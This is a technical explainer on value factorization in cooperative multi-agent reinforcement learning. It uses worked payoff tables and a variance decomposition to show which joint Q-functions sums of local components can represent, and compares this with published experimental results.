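# Factored Q-functions in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: what sums of local components can and cannot represent

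## Independent, joint and factored learners

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a traffic signal or a player in a simulated football match. After the agents act, the environment returns one number, the reward, which they all share. Much of the difficulty of the field arises because this number doesn't show what each agent contributed. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a two-player football team rewarded only for goals. If one player improves first, shots by the other bring worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

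In value-based methods, agents estimate the total reward to expect from each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. A team can organise these estimates in three ways. An independent learner learns values only for its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. A joint learner is a single learner that keeps a separate value for every combination of the team's actions. A factored learner also estimates the value of whole combinations, but as a sum of smaller functions, called local components, that each depend on the actions of only a few agents. In *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2021) describe factoring as a middle ground that should represent the value of coordination better than independent learning does and cope with large teams better than a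 joint learner does. How much a team gains from factoring depends a good deal on its payoffs.

### One-shot games and the joint Q-function

The cooperative one-shot game is the simplest setting in which the three learners behave differently. Each of n agents has a finite set of actions. All agents choose at the same time, the team receives its reward, and the game ends. The reward depends only on the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n). The joint Q-function, Q(a), gives the expected total reward for each joint action, which in a one-shot game is the payoff. Solving the game means finding the joint action with the largest Q(a).

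One small game of this kind serves as an example throughout. It comes from Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, and it has two agents with three actions each, A, B and C:

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is (A, A), which pays 8. If only one agent plays A, the team loses 12, and if neither does, it gets 0. The game is easy to solve from the payoff table, but the agents never see the table and receive only one number after each play. The game has long been used as a test case, and *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) still uses it, with a payoff of 12 for (A, A) instead of 8.

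### Learning values from samples

Q-learning is the standard way to estimate such values from play. For a one-shot game the rule is short. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, write it as

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r − Q(a)]

where r is the reward that has just arrived and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The bracket is the error, the gap between what came and what the learner expected. Suppose the estimate for (A, A) starts at 0 and α is 0.1. The first reward of 8 moves the estimate to 0.8, the second moves it to 1.52, and with enough repetitions it approaches 8.

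Most tasks last longer than one move. The environment then has a state s, the situation at a given moment, and an action changes the state as well as earning a reward. The rule becomes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the next state and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. The quantity r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) is the learning target. It is a bootstrapped target, meaning that half of it is the learner's own current estimate of what the next state is worth. An error in that estimate therefore leaks backwards into the value of earlier states. One-shot games leave this complication out, since their target is just r. That makes them a clean test: when a learner gets a one-shot game wrong, the cause has to lie in what it can represent or in which joint actions it samples.

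The general model for a cooperative task with many steps is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, a Dec-POMDP consists of:

- a set of agents, and a set of actions for each;
- a set of states, with probabilities for moving from one state to the next under each joint action;
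- one reward function R(s, a), which the whole team shares;
- a set of private observations for each agent, with probabilities for who observes what;
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor.

The agents may never see the state. Each agent receives its own observation, keeps a history h_i of its past actions and observations, and chooses its next action from that history alone, although the reward and the next state depend on all the agents' actions. The one-shot game is the case with one state and one step. The fully observable case, where every agent sees the state, lies between these two. It is much easier than the general case because a learner can work out the best joint action for each state, and each agent can then look up its own part.

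### The three learners and their losses

For a one-shot game each learner comes down to what it stores and which error it shrinks.

The independent learner for agent i stores Q_i(a_i), one number for each of its own actions, and trains it on the team reward. Its loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

L_i = ½ [Q(a) − Q_i(a_i)]²

Here Q(a) is the reward that came back after the joint action a. The formula has a mismatch in it: the reward depends on all n actions and the estimate on only one. The best that the learner can do is average. Amato gives the general expression for what independent Q-learning estimates, and in a one-shot game it reduces to

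Q_i(a_i) = Σ P(a_−i | a_i) Q(a_i, a_−i)

where a_−i stands for the other agents' actions and P for how often they occurred in training when agent i played a_i. So the number that agent 1 holds for A depends on how often agent 2 happened to play A, B or C in the meantime, and it drifts when agent 2's habits change. This drift is non-stationarity, and a common claim for factoring is that it spares the agents the problem.

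The joint learner stores an estimate Q̂(a) for every joint action and minimises

L = ½ [Q(a) − Q̂(a)]²

A joint learner, as the term is used here, is a single learner that stores a separate value for each joint action and picks the joint action with the highest value for the whole team. It therefore does not average over teammates' behaviour. Claus and Boutilier's "joint action learner" is slightly different. Each agent keeps its own copy of the joint values and counts how often each teammate has chosen each action. To choose its own action, it weights the joint values by those frequencies, and so averages them over its teammates' behaviour.

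The factored learner stores one function for each local component, or factor. If e is a small group of agents and a_e is the list of their actions, then

Q̂(a) = Σ_e Q_e(a_e)

L = ½ [Q(a) − Σ_e Q_e(a_e)]²

In many teams, each decision directly affects only a few others. *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) gives the example of a manager who runs one section of a warehouse. Her part of the total value depends on her stock, her orders and the sales manager's prices, but it may not depend directly on what the customer support team does. A coordination graph represents this structure with agents as nodes and one edge for each local component. When a component covers three or more agents, its edge joins all of them and the graph becomes a hypergraph.

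The loss contains a single error, and that error is used to correct every component that contributed to the sum. Guestrin and colleagues point out that the gradient of a sum splits into separate terms, so an agent that knows the shared error can update its own component without knowing how the others work internally. One agent could use a neural network and its neighbour a quite different approximator.

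### Same networks, different loss

A factored learner with one agent per component, so that Q̂(a) = Q_1(a_1) + … + Q_n(a_n), stores exactly what a team of independent learners stores. Castellini and colleagues use this in their experiments, training identical networks with either a separate loss for each network or one shared loss. Each network represents a group of agents and has a single hidden layer of 16 units and one output for each combination of the group's actions. With one agent per network, the separate losses give independent Q-learning, and the shared loss gives value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues.

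Two plays of the 3-by-3 game show where the losses differ. Every entry starts at 0, and α is 0.1. The agents first play (A, A) and receive 8, then play (A, B) and receive −12.

| | Agent 1's entry for A | Agent 2's entry for A | Agent 2's entry for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, after (A, A) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Independent, after (A, B) | −0.48 | 0.80 | −1.20 |
| Factored, after (A, A) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
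| Factored, after (A, B) | −0.48 | 0.80 | −1.28 |

After the first play, the independent and factored learners hold the same values. At the second play, the independent agent 2 compares −12 with its own entry for B, which is 0, and changes that entry by a tenth of the error, or −1.2. Under the shared loss, the prediction for (A, B) is 0.80 + 0, so the error is −12.8 and both agents' entries change by −1.28. The difference of 0.08 in agent 2's update is small, but it comes from the only difference between the methods in this game, which recurs at every update. The factored learner's error takes the teammate's entry into account, while the independent agent's error uses only its own.

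The shared loss also changes what the entries mean. An independent learner's entry estimates an expected reward, though that reward also depends on what the other agents do. A factored component's entry need not estimate anything by itself. Adding 5 to all of agent 1's entries and subtracting 5 from all of agent 2's leaves every sum, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Sunehag and colleagues do not require their components to be action values for any particular reward. Such a component is better called a utility, a score that ranks an agent's own actions. When each component belongs to one agent, that ranking is all the agent needs to act. If each agent takes the action with its highest entry, their joint action maximises the sum. This satisfies, at least for the sum, the requirement that later work calls individual-global-max (IGM).

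In multi-step tasks, the same contrast applies to the bootstrapped target. An independent learner's target, r + γ max Q_i(h_i′, a_i′), uses its own best next value. A factored learner's target, r + γ max_a′ Σ_e Q_e(a′_e), uses the best next value of the whole sum, where each component also depends on the state or history information available to its agents. When components overlap, finding that maximum requires a separate computation.

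### A short history

Comparisons of independent and cooperative learners go back at least to Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993), in which simulated hunters chased prey on a grid. When a capture took two hunters, those that could sense their partners started slowly but ended up better than independent ones. Tan also noted that the number of situations a hunter must distinguish can grow exponentially with the number of partners it senses. In 1998 Claus and Boutilier gave the distinction between independent and joint action learners its usual form. They found that joint action learners did not do much better, since each agent still chose by averaging over its teammates' actions. Around 2001 Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, wrote the joint value as a sum of local functions over a coordination graph, for problems where the planner already has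 a model of the environment. Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr then learned the local functions from experience in 2002. In 2006 Kok and Vlassis developed what Amato describes as sparser approximations of the factored Q-function. VDN brought the sum into deep learning in 2017, with one component per agent and no graph.

### What each learner has to store

Take six agents with three actions each, the size of the larger games that Castellini and colleagues study. One function per agent needs 6 × 3 = 18 entries, whether the agents train independently or as a sum. A component for every pair of agents needs 15 pairs × 9 combinations = 135 entries. The joint table needs 3⁶ = 729. With n agents and m actions each, the counts grow as follows, with the numeric columns for m = 3:

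| Stored functions | Entries | 6 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per agent | n·m | 18 | 30 | 60 |
| One per pair | ½n(n−1)·m² | 135 | 405 | 1,710 |
| Joint table | mⁿ | 729 | 59,049 | 3,486,784,401 |

The count in the first row grows in proportion to the number of agents, and the count in the second grows roughly with the square of that number. The joint table triples in size with each added agent. In a task with many steps, these counts are for a single situation, and the number of situations also multiplies for the joint learner, because it has to distinguish every combination of the agents' histories.

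Factoring saves storage only while the groups stay small. A component for every group of three among the six agents takes 20 × 27 = 540 entries, compared with 729 for the joint table. A component for every group of four takes 15 × 81 = 1,215 entries, more than the joint table. A designer can also use only some of the groups. Splitting the six agents into three fixed pairs takes 27 entries, but then no component covers agents from different pairs.

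Factoring saves memory, but the larger benefit is in data. Each play of the game updates one entry in every component, so the entries of small components are updated far more often. If the six agents play 100,000 joint actions uniformly at random, the length of a training run in Castellini and colleagues' experiments, each entry of the joint table gets about 137 visits, each pair entry about 11,000, and each single-agent entry about 33,000. A network with one output per joint action also gets about 137 samples per output, but its outputs share a hidden layer, so they are not learned entirely separately.

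In the 3-by-3 game, the joint learner stores nine numbers, one for each pair of actions, and it finds the 8 once its entry for (A, A) is the largest. Two independent learners store six numbers, three each, and none of them is specific to (A, A). For the team to find the 8, each agent's entry for A has to exceed its entries for B and C, even though that entry takes in a −12 every time the agent plays A and its partner does not. A factored learner with a single component for the pair is the same as the joint learner. With one component per agent, it stores six numbers, and the nine sums they form have to be close enough to the payoff table that (A, A) has the largest sum. Whether any six numbers can do that is a question of arithmetic, to be settled before any question about training.

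## What a sum of local components can represent

If a two-agent payoff table is a sum of single-agent terms, the difference between any two rows is the same in every column. The 3-by-3 game does not have this property. The same check extends to larger teams and larger components, where it identifies the parts of a payoff that a given coordination graph cannot represent. Omitting these parts always makes the approximation less accurate, but it does not always reduce the reward the team receives.

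### The test for two agents

Suppose a two-agent payoff really is a sum, Q(a, b) = u(a) + v(b). Let the first agent switch from a′ to a while the second keeps playing b. The payoff changes by u(a) − u(a′), and b has dropped out. So when a payoff is a sum, an agent's gain from changing its action is the same whatever its partner does. Writing this gain for two partner actions, b and b′, and setting the two equal gives

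Q(a, b) − Q(a′, b) − Q(a, b′) + Q(a′, b′) = 0 for all a, a′, b, b′.

The condition is also sufficient. Let a₀ and b₀ be any fixed reference actions. Substituting them for a′ and b′ in the condition gives Q(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) for every a and b, where u(a) = Q(a, b₀) and v(b) = Q(a₀, b) − Q(a₀, b₀).

The 3-by-3 game fails the test badly. If the partner plays A, switching from B to A raises the payoff from −12 to 8, a gain of 20. If the partner plays B, the same switch lowers it from 0 to −12. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through these four cells, in which both agents play A or B. The left side of the condition is 20 − (−12) = 32, but it must be zero for a sum, so the errors in the four cells have to add up to the difference. If they are spread evenly, each cell has an error of 8, and more data does not reduce it.

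Unlike the nine cells of the table, the nine sums can't all vary independently, because they depend on only five free numbers. The components store six numbers, but one is redundant because adding a constant to one component and subtracting it from the other leaves every sum unchanged. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023) give the general count in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* as the total number of entries, minus the number of components, plus one. They study one decision-maker who combines several medical treatments, but the algebra is the same with treatments in place of agents.

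### Splitting a payoff by interaction order

With three or more agents, a payoff can depend on pairs, on triples or on the whole team at once. The Hoeffding decomposition, also known as the ANOVA decomposition (for analysis of variance), sorts a payoff into these parts. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Priority Coordination Games*, use it to study vehicles that choose priority levels at a junction. It works with averages in which all joint actions count equally:

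- The mean, g_∅, is the average payoff over all joint actions.
- The single-agent effect g_i(a_i) is the average payoff when agent i plays a_i, minus the mean.
- The pair effect g_ij(a_i, a_j) is the average payoff when i and j play a_i and a_j, minus the mean and minus both single-agent effects.
- For any group T, the general recipe is to average over the actions of everyone outside T, then go through the agents in T one at a time, each time subtracting from the function its average over that agent's actions.

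The effects add up to the payoff:

Q(a) = Σ_T g_T(a_T)

where T runs over all groups of agents, from the empty group to the full team. The interaction order of an effect is the number of agents in its group.

Each effect averages to zero over the actions of any one of its agents, and effects of different groups are uncorrelated. The variance of the payoff over all joint actions is therefore the sum of the variances of the effects, so one can calculate what share comes from single agents, from pairs, and from larger groups.

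### When a set of factors is exact

A factored Q-function can match a payoff exactly if and only if every non-zero effect belongs to a group that fits inside some factor.

If g_T is zero for every group T that fits inside no factor, then assigning each remaining effect to one factor that contains its group, and adding up the effects in each factor, gives components that sum to Q. Conversely, suppose the components sum to Q, and let T be a group that fits inside no factor. Each component then ignores at least one agent in T. A function that ignores an agent equals its own average over that agent's actions, so the subtraction in the recipe for g_T reduces every component to zero, and g_T is therefore zero. For two agents with one component each, the only group that fits inside no factor is the pair, so the condition reduces to the four-payoff test.

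When no exact match exists and every joint action is equally frequent in the data, the best fit in squared error keeps the effects whose agents all belong to a single factor and drops the rest. Its mean squared error is the total variance of the dropped effects. Uneven sampling can change the best fit, but not whether an exact match exists.

The rule makes it easy to see what any coordination graph can represent. In *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019), a graph without edges is VDN, and each added edge lets the sum represent the joint actions of one more pair of agents. If six agents are split into three fixed pairs, the sum can represent only three of the fifteen pair effects. Garrido-Merchán notes that a pairwise decomposition is exact if the payoff is a sum of two-agent games, one per edge of the graph.

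It is also possible to count how much of the space of payoffs a sum covers. An effect for a group of k agents with m actions each has (m − 1)^k free numbers, because it must average to zero over each agent's actions. For six agents with three actions, this gives:

| Components | Entries stored | Free numbers in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| One per agent | 18 | 13 |
| One per pair | 135 | 73 |
| One per group of three | 540 | 233 |
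| One per group of four | 1,215 | 473 |
| Joint table | 729 | 729 |

With six agents and three actions each, even a sum of components for every group of four agents can't represent every payoff, because 256 of the 729 dimensions of the space of payoff functions belong to interactions among five or six agents.

A team of n agents has 2ⁿ groups, which *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) gives as the reason a full expansion is impractical for large teams. Many methods therefore stop at pairs. *Factorized Q-Learning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2019) borrows this idea from recommender systems, keeping single and pairwise terms and ignoring interactions among three or more agents. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) uses the same cut-off to justify a network that works with learned concepts in place of agents' actions,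 and calls the cut-off an inductive bias, a built-in assumption about what the answer looks like. The assumption may well be reasonable for a given task, but the mathematics does not guarantee that high-order effects are small.

### The best additive fit of the 3-by-3 game

Suppose the agents play all nine joint actions of the 3-by-3 game equally often. The mean payoff is −4.44. An agent that plays A gets −5.33 on average, and an agent that plays B or C gets −4. The single-agent effects are therefore −0.89 for A and +0.44 for B and C. Adding the mean and the two agents' effects gives the best additive fit:

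| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −6.22 | −4.89 | −4.89 |
| **B** | −4.89 | −3.56 | −3.56 |
| **C** | −4.89 | −3.56 | −3.56 |

The joint action with the highest payoff, 8, has the lowest fitted value. The four joint actions tied for the highest fitted value all have payoff 0, so a team that acts on the fit gets 0 instead of 8.

The sum's six stored numbers give a mean squared error of 50.6. Predicting the mean payoff, −4.44, for every joint action gives an error of 51.4, the variance of the payoffs. The improvement is small because 98% of the variance lies in the pair effect, which a sum of local components cannot represent.

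Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive a formula for the components themselves. It holds when the agents choose their actions independently of one another during data collection and every joint action has some chance of occurring. For a one-shot game it reads

Q_i(a_i) = E[Q | a_i] − ((n − 1)/n) · E[Q] + w_i

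where E[Q | a_i] is the average payoff when agent i plays a_i, E[Q] is the average over all the data, and the w_i are arbitrary constants that sum to zero. With the w_i at zero, each agent's entry for A is −5.33 + 2.22 = −3.11, and its entries for B and C are −4 + 2.22 = −1.78. Two entries of −3.11 make the −6.22 in the table.

The first term of the formula is what an independent learner estimates from the same data, and the other two do not depend on the agent's action. So in a one-shot game with data of this kind, a sum with one component per agent ranks each agent's actions in the same order as independent learning does. The shared loss changes each component's values but not the greedy actions. To choose different actions from the same data, a team needs components that cover more than one agent.

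### What "value of coordination" can mean

Factoring is supposed to capture the "value of coordination" better than independent learning does, but the phrase is loose. Castellini and colleagues do not define it, though they test separately how far the learned values are from the true ones and whether they rank the joint actions correctly. For a given payoff, the phrase could sensibly refer to either of two quantities.

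Two quantities measure the limits of an additive fit. The first is the share of the payoff's variance that lies in effects of order two and above, which single-agent terms can't express. The second is the reward a team loses by ignoring coordination, that is, by acting on the best additive fit instead of taking the best joint action.

The two can disagree even among three similar versions of the running example: one without action C, the original, and one that subtracts 30 from the team's reward for each agent that plays C.

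| Game | Mean squared error of the additive fit | Share of variance of order two | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 64 | 89% | 0 |
| A, B and C | 50.6 | 98% | 8 |
| A, B and C, with a fine of 30 for each C | 50.6 | 12% | 8 |

Without C, an agent that plays A has a partner who also plays A half the time. A averages −2, against −6 for B, and the additive fit ranks (A, A) first although every value in it is wrong by 8. Adding C, an exact copy of B, lowers the chance that the partner plays A to a third, and A becomes the worst action on average. The fine doesn't change how the agents affect each other, but it adds enough single-agent variance to reduce the share of variance that the additive fit misses to 12%, while the loss stays at 8. A larger fine could make that share arbitrarily small.

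Accuracy and reward are connected in one direction. Suppose the estimate Q̂ is within ε of the payoff for every joint action. Let a* be the best joint action and â the one that the estimate ranks first. Then

Q(a*) ≤ Q̂(a*) + ε ≤ Q̂(â) + ε ≤ Q(â) + 2ε

so acting on the estimate loses at most 2ε. The argument doesn't run backwards: a large error limits nothing, but it may also cost nothing, because the loss depends only on which joint action comes out on top.

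In the 3-by-3 game, the largest error of the least-squares fit is 14.2, at (A, A), so the bound permits a loss of up to 28.4. The actual loss is 8. A different additive fit, which gives each agent 0 for A and −4 for B and C, has a smaller largest error. Its sums are 0 at (A, A), −4 where exactly one agent plays A, and −8 where neither does. Every cell is off by exactly 8, which is the smallest worst-case error any sum can achieve here, and (A, A) has the highest sum. Six local values are therefore enough to identify the best joint action of this game, although they can't reproduce its payoffs. However, this fit has a mean squared error of 64, so training on uniform data with a squared loss yields the least-squares fit instead, whose mean squared error is 50.6.

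Tang and colleagues explore the same gap with a small family of problems. In one case, each of two sub-actions is worth 1 alone, and the combination is worth 2 + β. The additive fit is exact only at β = 0. Otherwise every fitted value is off by |β|/4, yet the fit still identifies the best option whenever β is at least −1. At β = 4, every value is off by 1 and the choice is right. At β = −1.5, every value is off by less than 0.4, but the fit ranks the combination highest, although it is worth 0.5 and a single sub-action is worth 1. In this example, the sign of the interaction matters more than its size. If two drugs each raise blood pressure and together raise it by more than the sum, an additive model still selects both. If together they lower it, the model is likely to go wrong, and Tang and colleagues advise against using it.

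A biased fit can be the better choice when data is scarce. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with three yes-or-no treatments, Tang and colleagues trained an additive model and a model with one output for each of the eight treatment combinations. The additive model isn't exact because two of the treatments affect blood pressure. It still consistently led to better treatment decisions with fewer than 5,000 training episodes, though the eight-output model eventually did better with more data. Extra data shrinks the random error of both models, but not the additive model's error from missing interactions.

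### Payoffs that pairs cannot express

A single pair component is enough for the 3-by-3 game. Parity is the standard example of a payoff that no sum of pair components can represent. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if the number of ones is even and 0 if it is odd. When any two agents' actions are fixed, the third agent's action decides the outcome, so the payoff averaged over the third agent's two actions is ½. All single-agent and pair effects are therefore zero, and the payoff is its mean, ½, plus a three-agent effect of +½ or −½. The best sum of single-agent and pair components is the constant ½, and its mean squared error equals the variance of the payoff.

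*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) proves directly that no sum of single-agent and pairwise terms can represent three-agent parity. The proof extends the four-payoff test to three agents by adding up the eight payoffs, with a plus sign where the number of ones is even and a minus sign where it is odd. Any term that ignores at least one agent contributes zero, because flipping that agent's action changes the sign but not the term, whereas the total for parity is 4. (The paper prints −2, but the proof needs only a nonzero total.) In larger teams, larger components do not improve the fit to parity until one of them covers every agent. With six agents, the best fit from a sum over all groups of five is still a constant.

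Parity is easy to play even though it is hard to represent, because half of all joint actions are optimal. A constant fit gives every joint action the same value, so the agents have to break ties. If they break them at random, they earn ½ on average. If each agent takes its lowest-numbered action, they earn 1 every time.

Tasks with milder high-order effects are probably more typical, and Kang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs*, construct one. Four agents choose A or B, and the payoff depends only on how many choose B:

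| Agents playing B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| Best pairwise fit, uniform sampling | 1.31 | −0.51 | −0.39 | 1.69 | 5.71 |
| Pairwise network trained by Kang and colleagues | 1.32 | −0.89 | −0.77 | 1.41 | 5.89 |

Their proof that no pairwise sum fits uses symmetry. If an exact sum existed, averaging it over all relabellings of the agents would give another exact sum, in which all agents share one single-agent function and all pairs share one pair function. Such a sum has five unknowns: the single-agent values for A and B, and the pair values for AA, AB and BB. The five payoffs give five linear equations in these unknowns. The coefficient matrix has rank 3, but adding the payoff column raises the rank to 4, so the equations have no solution.

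If k agents play B, a symmetric pairwise sum contains k single-agent terms for B, k(k − 1)/2 pair terms for BB, and so on, so it is a quadratic function of k. Taking differences between neighbouring values of a quadratic three times always gives zero. The third differences of the payoffs in the table are −0.3 and 7.5, so no symmetric pairwise sum can represent them.

About 28% of the variance of this payoff comes from effects of order three and four, compared with all of it for parity. Kang and colleagues trained their pairwise network on agents acting entirely at random, so it saw every joint action. The network's values are close to the least-squares fit, which suggests that most of its error comes from the pairwise form of the sum rather than from the training.

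The error is harmless in this game alone, because four Bs still has the highest fitted value. But Kang and colleagues placed the game behind an earlier choice, in which agent 1 decides whether the team plays it or moves to a state where the reward is 7 whatever the agents do. The network's estimates were 6.91 for the safe option and 5.85 for the game, so the team took the 7 and missed the 8. Choosing well within one state requires only the right ranking of joint actions, but choosing between states also requires values of about the right size. Kang and colleagues' own method passes the single and pairwise terms through a small non-linear network instead of adding them. Its estimates were 7.95 for the game and 8.02 for four Bs, and the team chose the better branch.

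### Why a component is not a value

The sum does not determine the individual entries of its components. With one component per agent, though, the only change that leaves the sum the same is adding a constant w_i to each agent's component, where the constants sum to zero, so the ranking of each agent's actions stays the same. For six agents with three actions each, five of these constants can be chosen freely, so the 18 stored entries contain only 13 free numbers.

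When components overlap, they can vary far more without changing their sum. Pairwise components for the same team store 135 entries, but their sum has only 73 free parameters. Any function of one agent's action can move from one of that agent's pair components to another, or between a pair component and the agent's utility (its single-agent term). *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that several coordination graphs can represent the same value function, and that in a connected graph the single-agent terms can merge entirely into the edge terms.

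With that much freedom, an agent's utility may not even rank its actions correctly. Gupta and colleagues use a two-agent game that pays 3 if both play 0, 2 if both play 1, and −1 if they differ. They write it as a utility of 1 for each agent that plays 1, plus a pair component of 3 for (0, 0), −2 for a mismatch and 0 for (1, 1). The sum is exact, yet agents that follow their own utilities both play 1 and earn 2 instead of 3. The same payoffs can also be written as a utility of 1 for each agent that plays 0, plus a pair component of 1 for (0, 0), −2 for a mismatch and 2 for (1, 1), and then the utilities favour the best joint action. Since both sums describe the same game, the agents can't choose the best action from the utilities alone and have to maximise the whole sum.

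This also makes it harder to tell from the components which agents need to coordinate. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, score the need for each edge by the variance of its pair component over the partner's actions, maximized over the agent's own action, and keep the highest-scoring edges. They also prove a lower bound on the probability that removing an edge leaves the two agents' greedy actions unchanged, and this bound rises as the variance falls. But the variance depends on how training divided the value among the components. A pair component that depends only on the partner's action gets a positive score, although it contains no interaction. They add a penalty on this variance during training, which should push such terms out of the edges and into the utilities.

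Moving terms between components does not change the Hoeffding effects. In a sum of single and pairwise terms, each pair effect is the pair component minus its averages over each agent's actions, plus its overall mean.

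## Tests on one-shot games with known payoffs

When a one-shot game is small enough to write out in full, an experimenter can compare every learned value with the true payoff. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) did this for games with six agents in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and their 2021 journal version added teams of nine and twelve. Their networks are tiny, but because the payoffs are known, one can calculate the error that each kind of sum should reach. In most of the six-agent games, the factored networks came very close to that error, so their errors mainly reflect what sums can represent.

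### Games, components and training rules

The experiments train the same networks with either one shared loss (the factored rule) or a separate loss for each component, which the researchers call a mixture of experts. Under the mixture rule each component predicts the whole team reward, so the joint estimate is the average of the components:

Q̂(a) = (1/|E|) Σ_e Q̂_e(a_e)

where |E| is the number of components. With one agent per component, the mixture rule is independent learning.

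Castellini and colleagues combined each rule with four ways of grouping the agents:

- one component per agent;
- a random partition, which splits the team into separate groups of the same size;
- overlapping groups, drawn at random, with as many groups as agents and every agent in at least one;
- a complete set, with a component for every possible group of a given size.

Groups had two or three agents, and later four or five in two of the harder games. With six agents, a complete set contains 15 pairs or 20 triples. A joint learner with one output per joint action served as a baseline.

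Every network used a learning rate of 0.00001. In preliminary runs, networks with two or three hidden layers did no better than networks with one. The researchers trained on 100,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured the mean squared error over all joint actions, how many joint actions the network ranked correctly, and how much reward the team would lose by taking the joint action with the highest learned value.

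The games, with payoffs for six agents, are:

- **Dispersion.** Each agent picks one of two actions, and the payoff is the size of the smaller group. An even split pays 3.
- **Sparse Dispersion.** An even split pays 3 and everything else pays 0.
- **Platonia Dilemma.** Each agent sends a telegram or stays idle. The team gets 6 if exactly one agent sends, and otherwise 0.
- **Climb Game.** Each agent picks A, B or C. The team gets 6 if everyone plays A, 3 if nobody does, and 0 otherwise.
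- **Penalty Game.** Everyone playing A, or everyone playing C, pays 6. Everyone playing B pays 3. If only some agents play B the payoff is 0, and if nobody does but the team mixes A and C it is −6.
- **Generalized Firefighting.** Six firefighters stand between seven houses in a row. Each sees the two houses beside it and goes to one of them. A burning house pays 2 if one firefighter comes and 3 if two come.
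- **Aloha.** Six islands form a two-by-three grid, and each may broadcast. A broadcast earns 2 if no neighbouring island broadcasts and costs 1 if one does.

Firefighting consists of 128 games, one for each pattern of burning houses. The networks treat each pair of an agent's observation and action as a single action, which gives the team 8,192 joint actions.

### Results with six agents

Castellini's doctoral thesis, *Improved Representations for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives the complete results. The mean squared errors are listed below, with the reward lost in brackets. "All pairs" and "all triples" are complete sets under the factored rule.

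| Game | Independent | One-agent sum | All pairs | All triples | Joint learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 0.62 (1.3) | 0.62 (1.7) | 0.09 (0) | 0.09 (0) | 0.00 (0) |
| Sparse Dispersion | 1.93 (2.1) | 1.93 (1.5) | 1.41 (0) | 1.41 (0) | 0.00 (0) |
| Platonia | 2.80 (6) | 2.22 (6) | 1.69 (6) | 1.69 (6) | 0.00 (0) |
| Climb | 0.71 (3) | 0.58 (3) | 0.25 (0) | 0.17 (3) | 0.17 (2.7) |
| Penalty | 2.71 (3) | 2.18 (3) | 1.29 (6) | 0.54 (3) | 1.60 (0.9) |
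| Firefighting | 3.55 (0.2) | 0.16 (0.2) | 0.00 (0) | 0.00 (0) | 1.29 (0.5) |
| Aloha | 8.26 (6) | 4.78 (6) | 0.91 (0) | 0.07 (0) | 1.13 (0) |

(The thesis gives larger losses for firefighting, such as 61.6 for the joint learner. No single firefighting game pays that much, so these must be totals over the 128 patterns, and the table has the average per pattern.)

In every row, larger components reduce the error or leave it unchanged, but they sometimes increase the reward lost. In the Penalty Game, moving from single agents to pairs cuts the error from 2.18 to 1.29 but doubles the reward lost. In the Climb Game, triples fit better than pairs but lose a reward of 3, while pairs lose none.

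### Explaining the errors by interaction order

Castellini and colleagues note that no method can predict how accurate a given factoring will be on a given problem. That is true when the payoffs are unknown. When they are known and sampling is uniform, the Hoeffding decomposition, which splits the variance of a payoff by interaction order, gives the smallest error that any sum can reach:

| Game | Total variance | One agent | Pairs | Triples | Four or more |
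|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 0.621 | 0 | 0.527 | 0 | 0.094 |
| Sparse Dispersion | 1.934 | 0 | 0.527 | 0 | 1.406 |
| Platonia | 3.059 | 0.844 | 0.527 | 0 | 1.688 |
| Climb | 0.766 | 0.183 | 0.329 | 0.098 | 0.156 |
| Penalty | 2.933 | 0.756 | 0.891 | 0.767 | 0.519 |
| Aloha | 9.797 | 5.016 | 3.867 | 0.844 | 0.070 |

The lowest possible error for pairs is the total minus the first two orders. In Aloha this is 0.91, and the lowest possible error for triples is 0.07. Both match the published errors. The largest gap in the table between the lowest possible error and the trained error is about 0.02, for triples in the Penalty Game.

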